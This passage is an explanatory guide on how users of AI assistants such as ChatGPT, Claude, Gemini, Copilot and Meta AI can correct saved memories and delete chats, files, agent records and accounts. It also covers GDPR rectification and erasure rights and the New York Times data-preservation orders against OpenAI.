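| CV in Library | Delete it and upload a new one | The chat in which she discussed the CV still quotes it |

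She should start with the CV, because replacing it has no downside. She should correct the saved memory next. The new memory system doesn't list individual items by default, so she may have to select "Saved memories" in the memory settings to find it, which switches her account to the older system. She can switch back with "Try improved memory". She should correct the summary last, since ChatGPT could otherwise rewrite it from sources she hasn't fixed. Those sources could include an old email signature if she has connected Gmail. She should also check her custom instructions.

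The chats are harder to deal with because both accurately record what she said at the time, and she may want to keep the notes on her pay. If she does, she can tell ChatGPT in a new chat that she stopped working as a pharmacy assistant in September 2026 and is now a training manager. The background process then has a dated statement to compare with the older ones. OpenAI designed the process to keep memories current, but its example is a trip to Singapore in a particular month. A job title has no end date, so nothing in the March and May chats would show that hers was out of date.

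She could also switch off Reference chat history, but to fix one line she would lose everything useful that ChatGPT had learned from her chats. OpenAI warns that deletions and updates may not take effect everywhere at once. To test the result, she can open a new chat, ask what her job is and check Sources. It makes sense to repeat the test a few weeks later, after ChatGPT has had time to revise the summary.

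### Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI

Claude sorts its memory by topic and saves to it during the chat. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as of August 31, 2026, users can open any topic in the settings and edit or delete it, and the change applies to every later conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who corrects her company's old name in one file, after which every new conversation uses the correct name.

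Claude's older memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, rewrites a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, and deleting a chat removes its content from the summary. The new version is better for correction, because no daily rewrite from old chats can undo an edit. It is worse for deletion, because memories remain after the chat they came from is deleted, and the user has to delete them separately. A corrected detail, such as an old job title, could still return because Claude can search past chats on paid plans unless the user switches that off. Each project (a separate workspace for related chats) also has its own memory, which may need the same correction.

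Anthropic keeps sensitive subjects such as health, ethnicity, religion and politics out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in. If the user does, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. If the user later opts out, Claude removes the sensitive items it saved. It never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. So by default, Claude would not remember that the runner takes blood pressure tablets.

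Users can switch off Claude's memory by pausing or resetting it. Pausing keeps existing memories but stops Claude from using them, while resetting permanently deletes them all. Claude does not later add conversations held during a pause to its memory. If an owner of a business account switches memory off for the organisation, this immediately deletes every member's memories.

Gemini keeps what users ask it to save separate from what it learns from their past chats. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, an undated help page, explains how to edit or delete each saved item under "Personal context". Learning from past chats began rolling out to free users worldwide in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026), and Google has since renamed the feature "memory". Users can ask Gemini whether it used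 past chats for an answer, and can now also view and manage a memory summary.

If Gemini learned something from a connected app, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect the app. If they do only one of these, Gemini may still find the information in a past chat or in the app. The CV in ChatGPT's Library poses a similar problem, which Google explains more plainly than OpenAI does. European users may not have this kind of personalisation, which Google calls Personal Intelligence. As of March 2026, Google did not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, although it announced new personalisation features for British users soon afterwards.

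In the Copilot app that Microsoft released on August 18, 2026, users can delete one saved memory or all of them. Microsoft's instructions do not mention editing, so the practical way to correct a memory is to delete it and tell Copilot the right version. Switching off saved memories does not delete them. In the older app, Microsoft told users that Copilot would forget its memories of their conversations if they switched personalisation and memory off. Someone used to the old setting could switch memory off in the new app and wrongly believe that the memories were gone.

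According to Microsoft, Copilot for work accounts asks users whether to save information that seems important. Microsoft tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete the saved memory and then switch off personalisation from chat history, which deletes everything Copilot has inferred from past chats. Alternatively, they can ask their employer's IT administrator to remove it.

Meta AI offered the least control when Fowler reviewed its settings in 2025. Users could delete individual memories but could not stop Meta AI from creating new ones.

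| Service and date | Where to look | How to correct an item | What switching memory off does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October 27, 2026 | Settings > Personalization > Memory | Edit the summary or the saved memory, or tell ChatGPT | Leaves past chats, from which ChatGPT may build new memories later |
| Claude, August 31, 2026 | Settings > Memory > Topics | Edit the topic or tell Claude | Pause keeps memories; reset deletes them |
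| Gemini, undated page | Settings & help > Personal context | Edit the saved item | Separate switches for saved information and past chats |
| Copilot app, August 18, 2026 | Settings > Personalization > Saved memories > Manage | Delete the item and restate it | Keeps saved memories |
| Meta AI, 2025 | Settings > Memory | Delete the item | No off switch |

Users can now also move memories from one assistant to another, including any mistakes in them. To import memories into Gemini, a user pastes a prompt from Google into her old assistant, which writes a summary of her preferences. She can correct the summary before pasting it into Gemini. Gemini also accepts a full chat history as a ZIP file, according to Google's *Make the switch*. If the runner imported her full history, it would include the March and May chats.

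### What researchers found in ChatGPT's saved memories

Dash and colleagues found 2,050 saved memories in ChatGPT exports donated by 80 users, most of whom lived in the United States or Europe. The memories came from 65 of those users. To determine whether the user or ChatGPT had initiated each memory, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for expressions such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained one, so they attribute the other 96% of memories to ChatGPT.

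Zaman and Hoque repeated the test on 1,057 of their donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found 7,051 memory updates from 766 of these users and classed 95.36% as automatic.

A keyword search would miss a request such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", and it could wrongly count a question about how to save money. It also checks only one message, so it would overlook a standing instruction from earlier in the chat. Dash and colleagues list only English expressions, although 30 of the 65 people with memories wrote mainly in other languages, which could have inflated their 96%. But Zaman and Hoque also searched for Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu expressions, allowed for misspellings, and got almost the same result. The exact percentage is uncertain, but ChatGPT clearly saved most of these memories without a direct request. These findings fit poorly with OpenAI's 2026 account of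 the old system, according to which saving depended on strong cues such as an instruction to remember.

Dash and colleagues also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify what the memories contained. It labelled 28% of them as containing personal data under the GDPR and 7% as falling in the GDPR's special categories, which include health, religion, ethnicity and political opinions and receive extra protection. More than half of the participants had at least one special-category memory, most often about health. The labels are approximate, because the model agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 memories. At the time, OpenAI stated that it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked.

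The 28% figure is also lower than the share of memories the law covers, because a note such as "wants to improve self-regulation" relates to the account holder even without a name or address. The right to correction would apply to nearly all 2,050 memories.

The study compared words to measure how well memories were grounded in what users had said. On average, 84% of a memory's wording also appeared in the user's history, but the researchers counted earlier memories as part of that history, so a wrong memory could make a later one look supported. The average was 47% when memories were compared with only the message that triggered the save. In a separate test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history and found weak or no support for 9%, or roughly 180 memories. Some of these may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access. Others were guesses. For example,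 one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana.

A grounded memory can still be out of date. The runner's old job title would pass both tests, because she did once write that she was a pharmacy assistant.

Zaman and Hoque, who focused on health, argue that ChatGPT turns passing symptoms into lasting traits, citing memories such as one that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". A cough that lasts two weeks may then influence answers for years. The concern is reasonable, but they did not count how often this happened, and their totals do not show that memory favours the most sensitive details. Active symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in chats but only 4% of those in memories, and high-risk material accounted for about 3.6% of both chats and memories. Their headline figure that 41% of memories disclose health information is also doubtful,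 because they placed 82% of memories in a risk category for entries with no personal health data.

Both teams studied the older list of saved memories, and nobody has yet published a comparable study of the summary that dreaming produces. Such a study may be hard to do. As of September 2026, Zaman and Hoque believed that ChatGPT's export no longer contained memory entries. If they are right, users will find only older saves in their export and will need an access request to see the rest. The two researchers also found no memory field in their own Claude and Gemini exports, although Anthropic states that Claude's exports include all memory data.

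### Do these controls satisfy the right to rectification?

Article 16 of the GDPR sets no form or procedure for corrections, and Article 12 requires companies to make it easy for people to exercise their rights. A settings control can therefore be a lawful way to provide correction. In some respects it is better than a formal request, because the user does not have to prove her identity again, produce evidence of her new job or wait up to a month. Claude's topics come closest to what Article 16 describes, because the user can read the stored text, change it and rely on the new version in later chats.

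The argument against relying on users to correct their data through the settings is that they can correct only what they can see. ChatGPT's summary omits some of what the service remembers, so a user could correct every error in it and still receive answers based on a mistake elsewhere. She can file an access request to find the rest, but that brings back the delay the settings were supposed to remove. The GDPR also requires companies themselves to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate and up to date, so they cannot leave all the checking to users, especially when ChatGPT saved most of the items without being asked.

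The law is less clear when a correction does not last. The March chat accurately records what the runner wrote, so Article 16 gives her no right to change it. But in a 2017 case about a candidate's exam script (C-434/16), the EU's Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the data was collected. The old title is accurate as part of a chat she can reread, but wrong when ChatGPT uses it to work out her present job. On this reading, OpenAI can keep the chat but should stop the old title from overriding her correction. California's rule that corrected information must stay corrected supports the same conclusion.

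"Don't mention this again" does not meet the standard for correcting a false statement, because it leaves the statement in place and only makes ChatGPT refer to it less often. It is weaker even than the right to restriction in Article 18, which stops nearly all use of disputed data. Switching memory off is also a poor substitute, since a person who asks for one correction has not asked to lose the whole feature.

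The settings also don't help people whose information is saved in another user's memories. If the runner tells ChatGPT that her sister has epilepsy and ChatGPT saves it, the sister can't view or change the entry and probably doesn't know it exists. She has the same right to correction as the runner, but OpenAI may reply that it cannot find an entry that identifies her only as a user's sister. She would probably have to name the runner's account, and it would be quicker to ask the runner to delete the memory.

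It is sensible for the account holder to try correcting an error in the settings first, and a written request is worth making if the error comes back. The request should cite Article 16 of the GDPR, quote the wrong statement, give the right one and mention the date of the earlier correction. It should also ask the company to confirm that the wrong statement will not return when the service next updates its memory. Unlike a correction typed into the settings, a written request starts the GDPR's one-month deadline for a reply.

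## Deleting chats, files and accounts

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from her screen immediately, but the company takes days or weeks to erase its own copies. Any files, memories and app connections created through the chat usually stay until she removes them separately.

### What happens after pressing delete

When a user deletes a chat, the service first hides it from the user's account and queues it for erasure. A large service stores the same text in several places, such as the main database, search indexes and temporary copies that speed up loading, and a background program has to erase it from each. The text may then remain in backups, which are copies of whole systems kept in case a database fails. Removing one person's chat from a backup is laborious, so companies generally wait for old backups to expire.

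As of November 2026, OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. It makes exceptions for chats it has already de-identified or must keep for security or legal reasons. Neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore a deleted chat, so the company may hold a conversation for up to a month after the user loses access to it.

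OpenAI does not make clear whether the 30 days include backups. It gives a specific period for backups only for Library files in business workspaces, which may remain in them for up to 30 additional days. Its promise to delete personal chats "from its systems" suggests that backups of those chats are also deleted within the first 30 days, but a cautious user would allow 60. Google's general retention policy, as it stood in 2025, was more explicit. It allowed about two months to delete data from live systems, including up to a month in which the user might still recover it, and up to six months for backups.

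The law tolerates some delay. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", and California's regulations make a special allowance for backups.

### Actions that resemble deletion

Archiving a ChatGPT conversation removes it from the sidebar but does not change how long OpenAI keeps it. Archive and Delete are in the same menu, and OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* explains that only Delete asks for confirmation. Users can find and delete archived chats under Settings > Data controls.

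Locking a chat also leaves it in place. OpenAI introduced locked chats on October 20, 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). To protect them from someone who picks up the phone, locked chats are hidden from the ordinary history and search and open only with a PIN or the device's authentication. Their retention and training settings stay the same.

Turning history off affects only later conversations. In Gemini, for example, switching off the setting that saves activity does not delete existing chats. Disconnecting an app also leaves old conversations that used its data in place, and the user has to delete each one.

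Cancelling a subscription or uninstalling the app leaves the account and its contents in place. Closing the account deletes the most data, but the user also loses access to chats they may have wanted to keep.

### Steps and periods at seven services

The entries for ChatGPT and Meta AI date from late 2026. The entries for the other five services are based on what the companies published in 2025, so users should check the current pages before relying on these entries. Each company makes exceptions to its stated periods, mostly for security and to meet legal duties.

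| Service and date | Delete one chat | Delete all chats | Delete the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September to November 2026 | Three dots beside the title > Delete | Settings > Data controls > Delete all chats | Settings > Account > Delete account |
| Gemini, 2025 | Menu beside the chat > Delete | Gemini Apps Activity > Delete > All time | Only by deleting the whole Google account |
| Claude, 2025 | Chat menu > Delete | Chats page > select all > Delete | Settings > Account > Delete account |
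| Copilot, 2025 | Chat menu > Delete | Microsoft privacy dashboard > Copilot > delete history | Only by closing the Microsoft account |
| Meta AI, November 2026 | Not covered on Meta's deletion page | Settings > Data & privacy > Manage your information > Delete all chats and media > Delete all | Not covered on Meta's deletion page |
| Grok, 2025 | Chat menu > Delete | Settings > Data controls > Delete all conversations | xAI account page > Delete account |
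| DeepSeek, 2025 | Chat menu > Delete | Settings > Delete all chats | Settings > Delete account |

| Service and date | Erasure after deletion | Automatic deletion of old chats | Temporary chat kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2026 | Within 30 days | None on personal accounts | Up to 30 days |
| Gemini, 2025 | About 2 months; backups up to 6 months | After 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or never | Up to 72 hours |
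| Claude, 2025 | Within 30 days | None | 30 days |
| Copilot, 2025 | No period stated | After 18 months | No period stated |
| Meta AI, November 2026 | No period stated | No period stated | No period stated |
| Grok, 2025 | Within 30 days | None | Within 30 days |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | No period stated | No period stated | No temporary mode |

A company does not necessarily break the law by leaving out a fixed storage period. Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to state either how long it will store data or the criteria it uses to decide, so a phrase such as "as long as necessary for the service" may be enough if the company explains what makes the data necessary. But without a fixed period, the user has no date after which she can complain that the company is late in deleting her data.

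The automatic deletion column may matter more in practice, since many people never delete anything. By default, Gemini deletes chats after 18 months, while ChatGPT keeps every conversation unless the user deletes it.

According to Meta, the "Delete all chats and media" option in Meta AI leaves the user's public posts online, along with other people's AI videos that include the user. "Remove from Feed" takes a post out of public view but keeps the image or video in the user's own media, from which they can post it again. A user who wants to remove both the public post and the saved copy has to use both options.

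### A diagnosis in ChatGPT

Suppose the runner in Lyon learns in February that she has an irregular heartbeat. On March 1 she discusses the diagnosis with ChatGPT and uploads her cardiologist's report, which ChatGPT saves to her Library. She connects her Gmail account so that ChatGPT can find the appointment letters, and it quotes two of them in its answer. ChatGPT also creates a saved memory, "has an irregular heartbeat". On March 10 she deletes the chat.

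| Item | Effect of deleting the chat on March 10 | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The chat, including the quoted letters | Leaves her view at once; due to be gone by April 9 | Nothing more to do |
| Report in Library | None | Deleting it from Library |
| Saved memory | None | Deleting it in the memory settings |
| Memory summary | May keep the diagnosis | Correcting the summary, then checking it again |
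| Gmail connection | None | Disconnecting Gmail |
| Original letters | None | Deleting them in Gmail |

On April 9, ChatGPT should no longer hold the conversation, but it still has the PDF report, the memory and access to her inbox. If she deletes the memory but not the report, ChatGPT could find the information about her heartbeat there again.

The medical report is the easiest item to miss. OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT* states that deleting a chat does not delete a file saved separately in Library. But in June 2026, OpenAI's older help page, *How do I delete files I upload?*, still advised users to delete a file by deleting the chat. A user who followed that advice could have unknowingly left her report in Library.

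Users have also had trouble deleting files from ChatGPT. In May 2026, TechRadar's *I couldn’t figure out how to delete old ChatGPT images* reported that the delete option appeared for new images but not for those made before the Library existed. In August, a user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Library Needs Multi select Bulk Delete for Files and Images* that about 3 GB of unwanted files, many from chats that no longer existed, had to be deleted one by one. OpenAI has since added a way to select several files at once.

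The Library may also have a Trash folder, from which users can restore a file for up to 30 days. OpenAI schedules deleted files for permanent deletion within 30 days, but does not explain whether that period starts when the file enters or leaves Trash. If it starts when the file leaves, a report that the runner deletes on March 10 could remain until May 9. She can avoid this uncertainty by opening Trash and selecting "Delete forever".

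A file in a ChatGPT project stays until someone deletes the file or the project. A file uploaded as knowledge for a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up for a particular purpose) stays until the user deletes the GPT. Deleting a file from Library also removes it from projects, though passages from it may remain in chats. If a user uploads a file to a shared folder that someone else owns, the file belongs to the folder's owner. If the owner later withdraws the user's access, the file stays in the folder and the user can no longer reach it.

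According to Digital Applied (2026), an industry guide, ChatGPT may create an index of a connected Gmail account, which is a less visible copy of the data. OpenAI deletes this index within 30 days of disconnection. If the runner disconnects Gmail on March 10, the index should also be gone by April 9. If she doesn't notice the connection until April 20 and disconnects it that day, the index may last until May 20.

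The memory summary has no firm deletion date. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, concluded from OpenAI's help pages that a summary built from a deleted chat can survive for another 30 days. That would put the limit at April 9 as well, if no other source still contains the diagnosis.

It is best to do everything in one sitting and to delete the chat last. Until then it is her only record of what she uploaded and connected. But if she leaves it for another day, ChatGPT may read it again and form new memories. The order would be:

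1. Save a copy of anything she needs, such as the cardiologist's report, outside ChatGPT. If she wants a full export, she should request it first and wait for it to arrive, which can take a week.
2. Disconnect Gmail in ChatGPT's settings, and withdraw ChatGPT's permission in her Google account as well.
3. Delete the report from Library (or Space, which replaces Library on some paid accounts), and then from Trash.
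4. Look for other copies of the report in projects, custom GPTs and shared folders.
5. Delete the saved memory and correct the memory summary.
6. Search her history for other chats that mention the diagnosis, and look through archived and locked chats, which she may have to check separately.
7. Delete the chats, and write down the date.
8. Check the memory summary after a few weeks, and the rest once 30 days have passed.

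The export on her computer also contains the diagnosis. If she made it only as a precaution, she should delete it when she has finished.

### Temporary chats

She would have avoided most of this by using a temporary chat, which creates no memories. While the chat stays temporary, ChatGPT also does not add it to the history, save its files to Library or use it for training.

OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that, for safety reasons, the company can store a copy of such a chat for as long as 30 days. The limit is the same for an ordinary chat that the user deletes the same day. Gemini's limit for temporary chats is 72 hours.

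If a user saves a temporary chat, OpenAI keeps it until she deletes it, and ChatGPT may save files from the chat to Library. Custom GPTs can also send information to outside companies during a temporary chat, and those companies may keep it for longer than 30 days under their own policies. On some business accounts the employer can retrieve temporary chats for 30 days, so a diagnosis that an employee mentions in one may not stay hidden from her employer.

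### Closing the account

When a user deletes her ChatGPT account, OpenAI promises to delete her data within 30 days, except for a limited set the law requires or permits it to keep. She cannot undo the deletion. According to OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, as of November 2026, she has to enter her email address or phone number, type DELETE and confirm. Someone who cannot sign in can use the Privacy Portal, but must still verify the email address or phone number on the account. People with business, education or healthcare accounts have to ask their organisation.

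The phone apps may ask users to sign in again before deleting an account, but signing in does not complete the deletion. If the app then returns to their chats, the account probably still exists. According to its help page *Oops! You do not have an account*, OpenAI sends one email when it receives the request and another when it has finished deleting the account, so users who don't get the second email have reason to ask whether the account was deleted.

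Deleting an OpenAI account cancels a subscription that OpenAI bills directly but not one that Apple bills. OpenAI also advises users to cancel Google Play subscriptions before deleting the account. Advertisers who use the same email address for their advertising account could lose access to it while their campaigns continue to incur charges.

OpenAI distinguishes between accounts that users delete and accounts that it deactivates, for example because someone broke its rules. The owner of a deactivated account can't sign in, but OpenAI does not describe her data as deleted, so she would need to send a deletion request. The 30-day period for reusing an email address does not apply to her. OpenAI refuses to reactivate email addresses that it disabled for violations, so it presumably keeps a record of them.

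When an account holder dies, relatives can ask OpenAI Support to delete the account, even without access to the dead person's email, and OpenAI reviews the request. This is a company practice. The GDPR does not require it because it protects only living people, though some countries have their own rules for the data of the dead.

### Agents that act through a user's accounts

An agent is an assistant that carries out tasks on its own, often by signing in to websites and apps as the user. OpenAI launched agents called dots on September 29, 2026, at first for its most expensive plans. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* now lists them as available to Plus subscribers too, including in Europe. A dot starts with what ChatGPT remembers about the user, and has its own computer and browser on OpenAI's servers. Meta launched Muse, a similar agent, in the United States in September 2026.

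An agent leaves more records than a chat does. If the runner asks a dot to find out what a heart scan would cost her, the task may leave a conversation with the dot, a browsing history, a signed-in session on her insurer's website, and the insurer's own log of the visit. Deleting the conversation would not delete the insurer's log, and it may not clear the browsing history or end the session.

When OpenAI let ChatGPT's cloud browser use signed-in websites in August 2026, it told users they could delete their browsing history, for one site or all sites, under Settings > Cloud browser > Browser data. The announcement gave no retention period. OpenAI's earlier browser agent, Operator, could keep chats and screenshots for up to 90 days after a user deleted them, compared with 30 days for an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, so the 30-day period may not cover everything an agent records.

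Since December 2, 2026, a ChatGPT dot has been able to log in to websites with passwords the user has saved, once the user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) warns that the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears its cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a visitor. OpenAI says it does not store passwords typed into the cloud browser, but an open session gives access without a password. Pausing a dot stops its work but does not sign it out.

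Some American users can also text their dot. OpenAI sends those messages through Linq, an outside messaging company, and the thread appears in the messaging app on the user's phone. Deleting records in ChatGPT would not delete that thread.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises a complete audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do. Users can disconnect a service at any time and tell Muse to "forget" particular things it has learned. Meta does not mention whether users can delete the audit trail or how long the company keeps it. "Forget" appears to concern what Muse knows about a person, so someone who tells it to forget a clinic may still find a booking with that clinic in the trail.

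The trail may be worth keeping for a while. If an agent orders the wrong item or sends an email it should not have, the trail may be the user's best evidence of what she did and did not approve. It would be reasonable for Meta to let users delete entries once a purchase or dispute is over, and to say when it deletes them itself.

Later in 2026, Meta plans to offer a version of Muse that encrypts the agent's computer, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds. If it works as Meta describes, destroying the key would make every encrypted copy unreadable, even in backups, so the user would not have to rely on Meta to find and erase each one.

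Neither company can remove the data an agent leaves elsewhere. An email that Muse sends is in the user's Sent folder and the recipient's inbox. A shop keeps the order, the payment company keeps the transaction, and tax law may require both to keep their records for years. Most of these organisations have no reason to treat a purchase by an agent differently from one the user made herself. As with connected apps, she has to write to each of them separately. An audit trail would help her work out which ones hold her data, so it is worth saving a copy before closing the agent's account.

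### Checking the result

OpenAI suggests a data export as a way to see which chats are still in an account. If the runner requests one after April 9 and the diagnosis appears in it, something has gone wrong or she has missed a copy. If it does not appear, the service may still hold it, because a service can leave deleted material out of an export. Meta confirms that its export omits content the user has deleted from her Meta AI account, so an export made the day after deletion would not show that content even if it remained on Meta's servers.

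She can also ask ChatGPT what it knows about her health, most safely in a temporary chat in "Personalized" mode. In an ordinary chat, a question such as "Do you still remember my irregular heartbeat?" would put the diagnosis back in her history. An open question is also better because ChatGPT might simply agree with a leading one. If the answer mentions her heart, some source of that information remains. An answer that doesn't mention it does not prove the information is gone, because ChatGPT may have failed to look it up and has no access to OpenAI's deletion queue or backups.

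A written request is the only one of these checks that obliges the company to answer. The runner can send it by the same routes as an access request. She should wait until the 30 days have passed, so that OpenAI cannot reply that deletion is still under way. She should give the date she deleted each item and ask OpenAI to confirm that it has erased the chat, the report, the memory and the Gmail index from live systems and backups. She should also ask it to list anything it has kept, why, and when it will delete it. If she sends the request on April 10, OpenAI should answer by May 10 unless it claims an extension.

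Even a clear written confirmation is the company's own account of its systems, so it cannot prove that no copy survives in a backup, a reviewer's file or a de-identified training set. It also does not cover what Gmail or her insurer holds. But it puts the company on record, and a false answer could count against the company in a complaint. The GDPR lets data protection authorities, but not users, demand access to a company's premises and equipment to check.

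## Copies that remain after deletion

OpenAI promises to erase deleted chats within 30 days, but under its exceptions it may keep a copy for years. Other companies make similar exceptions, and sharing a chat through a public link may also create further copies.

| Copy | Ground a company can claim | How long it may last | How a user can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat under a legal hold | Court order or legal claims | Until the court or the parties release it | Company announcement, court records or a written request |
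| Chat that a reviewer has seen | No longer linked to the account | Up to 3 years at Google | Written request, though the company may say it cannot find the chat |
| Flagged chat or safety score | Security | Up to 7 years for scores at Anthropic | Access request |
| De-identified chat | No longer personal data | No limit stated by OpenAI | Seldom possible |
| Shared link | None, because the user can withdraw it | Until withdrawn, or longer if others copied it | List of shared links in the settings |

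### The New York Times order

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training AI models on its articles. It also alleged that people used ChatGPT to read those articles without paying. To prove this, the Times and other publishers wanted OpenAI's output logs, its records of ChatGPT's answers.

In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. When the publishers asked again, OpenAI still did not say whether it would set those chats aside without a court order. On May 13 Wang therefore ordered the company to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise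 be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as businesses that used OpenAI's models in their own products, unless they had an agreement that OpenAI would not store their data. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt, so a small firm on the Team plan had less protection than a large one on Enterprise. OpenAI moved the chats to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It published this explanation on June 5, more than three weeks after the order, and until then people who deleted a chat had little reason to doubt OpenAI's promise to erase it within 30 days.

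Within days, Wang denied OpenAI's request to reconsider the order because she thought it was too early to weigh its burden against its usefulness, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would delete their chats to hide what they had done. In its objection of June 3, 2025, OpenAI replied that the publishers had no evidence of this, that it already kept tens of billions of chats they could sample, and that full compliance would take months of engineering.

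Stein rejected the appeal on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, a news report from that summer, he also pointed out that OpenAI's user agreement allows it to keep data for legal proceedings. The inference is plausible, but it supports keeping a sample of deleted chats better than it supports keeping all of them. Wang had ordered sampling on May 29, and a later order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* set out how OpenAI should draw two random samples from the preserved data. The duty to keep everything else continued for four more months.

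A few ChatGPT users tried to join the case, but the court refused because they were not parties to it. *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats*, an October 2025 news report, states that the publishers had begun searching the logs by July. But OpenAI said in October that it would not turn the preserved data over to anyone "at this time". Both statements could be true if the publishers searched samples on OpenAI's systems.

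### What OpenAI still holds

OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on October 9. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

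OpenAI says the remaining data comes from April to September 2025. The period probably starts in April because chats deleted that month were still awaiting erasure when the order arrived. If the runner in Lyon had deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI would have kept it for longer than 30 days, but the agreement allowed the company to erase it that October. If a friend in Montreal had done the same, OpenAI would probably still have her chat.

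The European exemption does not cover accounts associated with 89 web domains that the publishers listed. OpenAI must keep preserving logs from these accounts wherever the users are. Most of the domains appear to be news or content sites, and they include Spanish and British addresses. Someone with a ChatGPT account at one of them may still be unable to have a chat erased, and would have to find the list in the court file to know why.

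No order releasing the preserved data seems to have appeared since. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on November 2, 2026 that the case was awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle some or all of it without a trial. An appeal could follow, so the hold may last for years.

### The 20 million chats

The publishers also asked for chats that users had not deleted. They proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then sought 120 million and settled for 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample covers chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes business, education and API customers. The article lists no exclusion for Europeans, so a chat the runner wrote in 2023 could be in the sample. The odds are low, because the sample contains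 fewer than one in 500 of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI drew it from.

OpenAI had expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million chats after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected on December 10, 2025, citing the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million, had any particular connection with their articles. It proposed finding those chats with search terms and using automated classifiers to describe the rest. It also complained that Wang had protected the Times's own ChatGPT logs from disclosure.

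Wang answered that the other chats mattered too, because OpenAI's defence relied partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. That is fair, since the publishers could hardly test the defence using only the chats that quoted their articles. But it doesn't explain why they needed the text of every chat, when classifiers could have shown how many were about recipes or homework.

Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026. He found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* adds that he gave weight to users having shared their messages with OpenAI voluntarily. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked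 or notified the users. They have no obvious way to find out whether the sample includes their chats, and deleting an original chat would not delete the copy.

The demands have since grown. On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers have also sought logs from Microsoft's Copilot, as Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports. On July 9, they asked the court to punish OpenAI for "discovery misconduct" (ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026)). The accusations include deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. No ruling on that request seems to have appeared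 by early December. A company facing a lawsuit therefore takes a risk by deleting chats promptly, even though its users may want it to.

### Can a US court order override the GDPR?

Article 17 of the GDPR has two exceptions that a company might use to justify a legal hold. One covers legal obligations, but only those under EU law or the law of a member state, so an order from a New York court does not qualify. The other lets a company keep data if doing so is necessary for the "establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". It exists because someone could otherwise use a deletion request to destroy evidence.

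OpenAI's best argument is that the second exception does not specify where the claim must be brought. A company being sued in New York has to defend itself there, and a court can penalise it for destroying evidence. OpenAI could add that it locked the chats away and used them for nothing else, which is close to what Article 18 allows for restricted data.

OpenAI would have to tell a European regulator that it needed to keep every deleted chat for the lawsuit, after telling the New York court that the publishers' demand was speculative and that a sample of other chats would do. The court order left the company no choice, but that does not prove the data was "necessary" as European law understands the term. A narrower hold, such as a random sample of deleted chats, would be much easier to defend.

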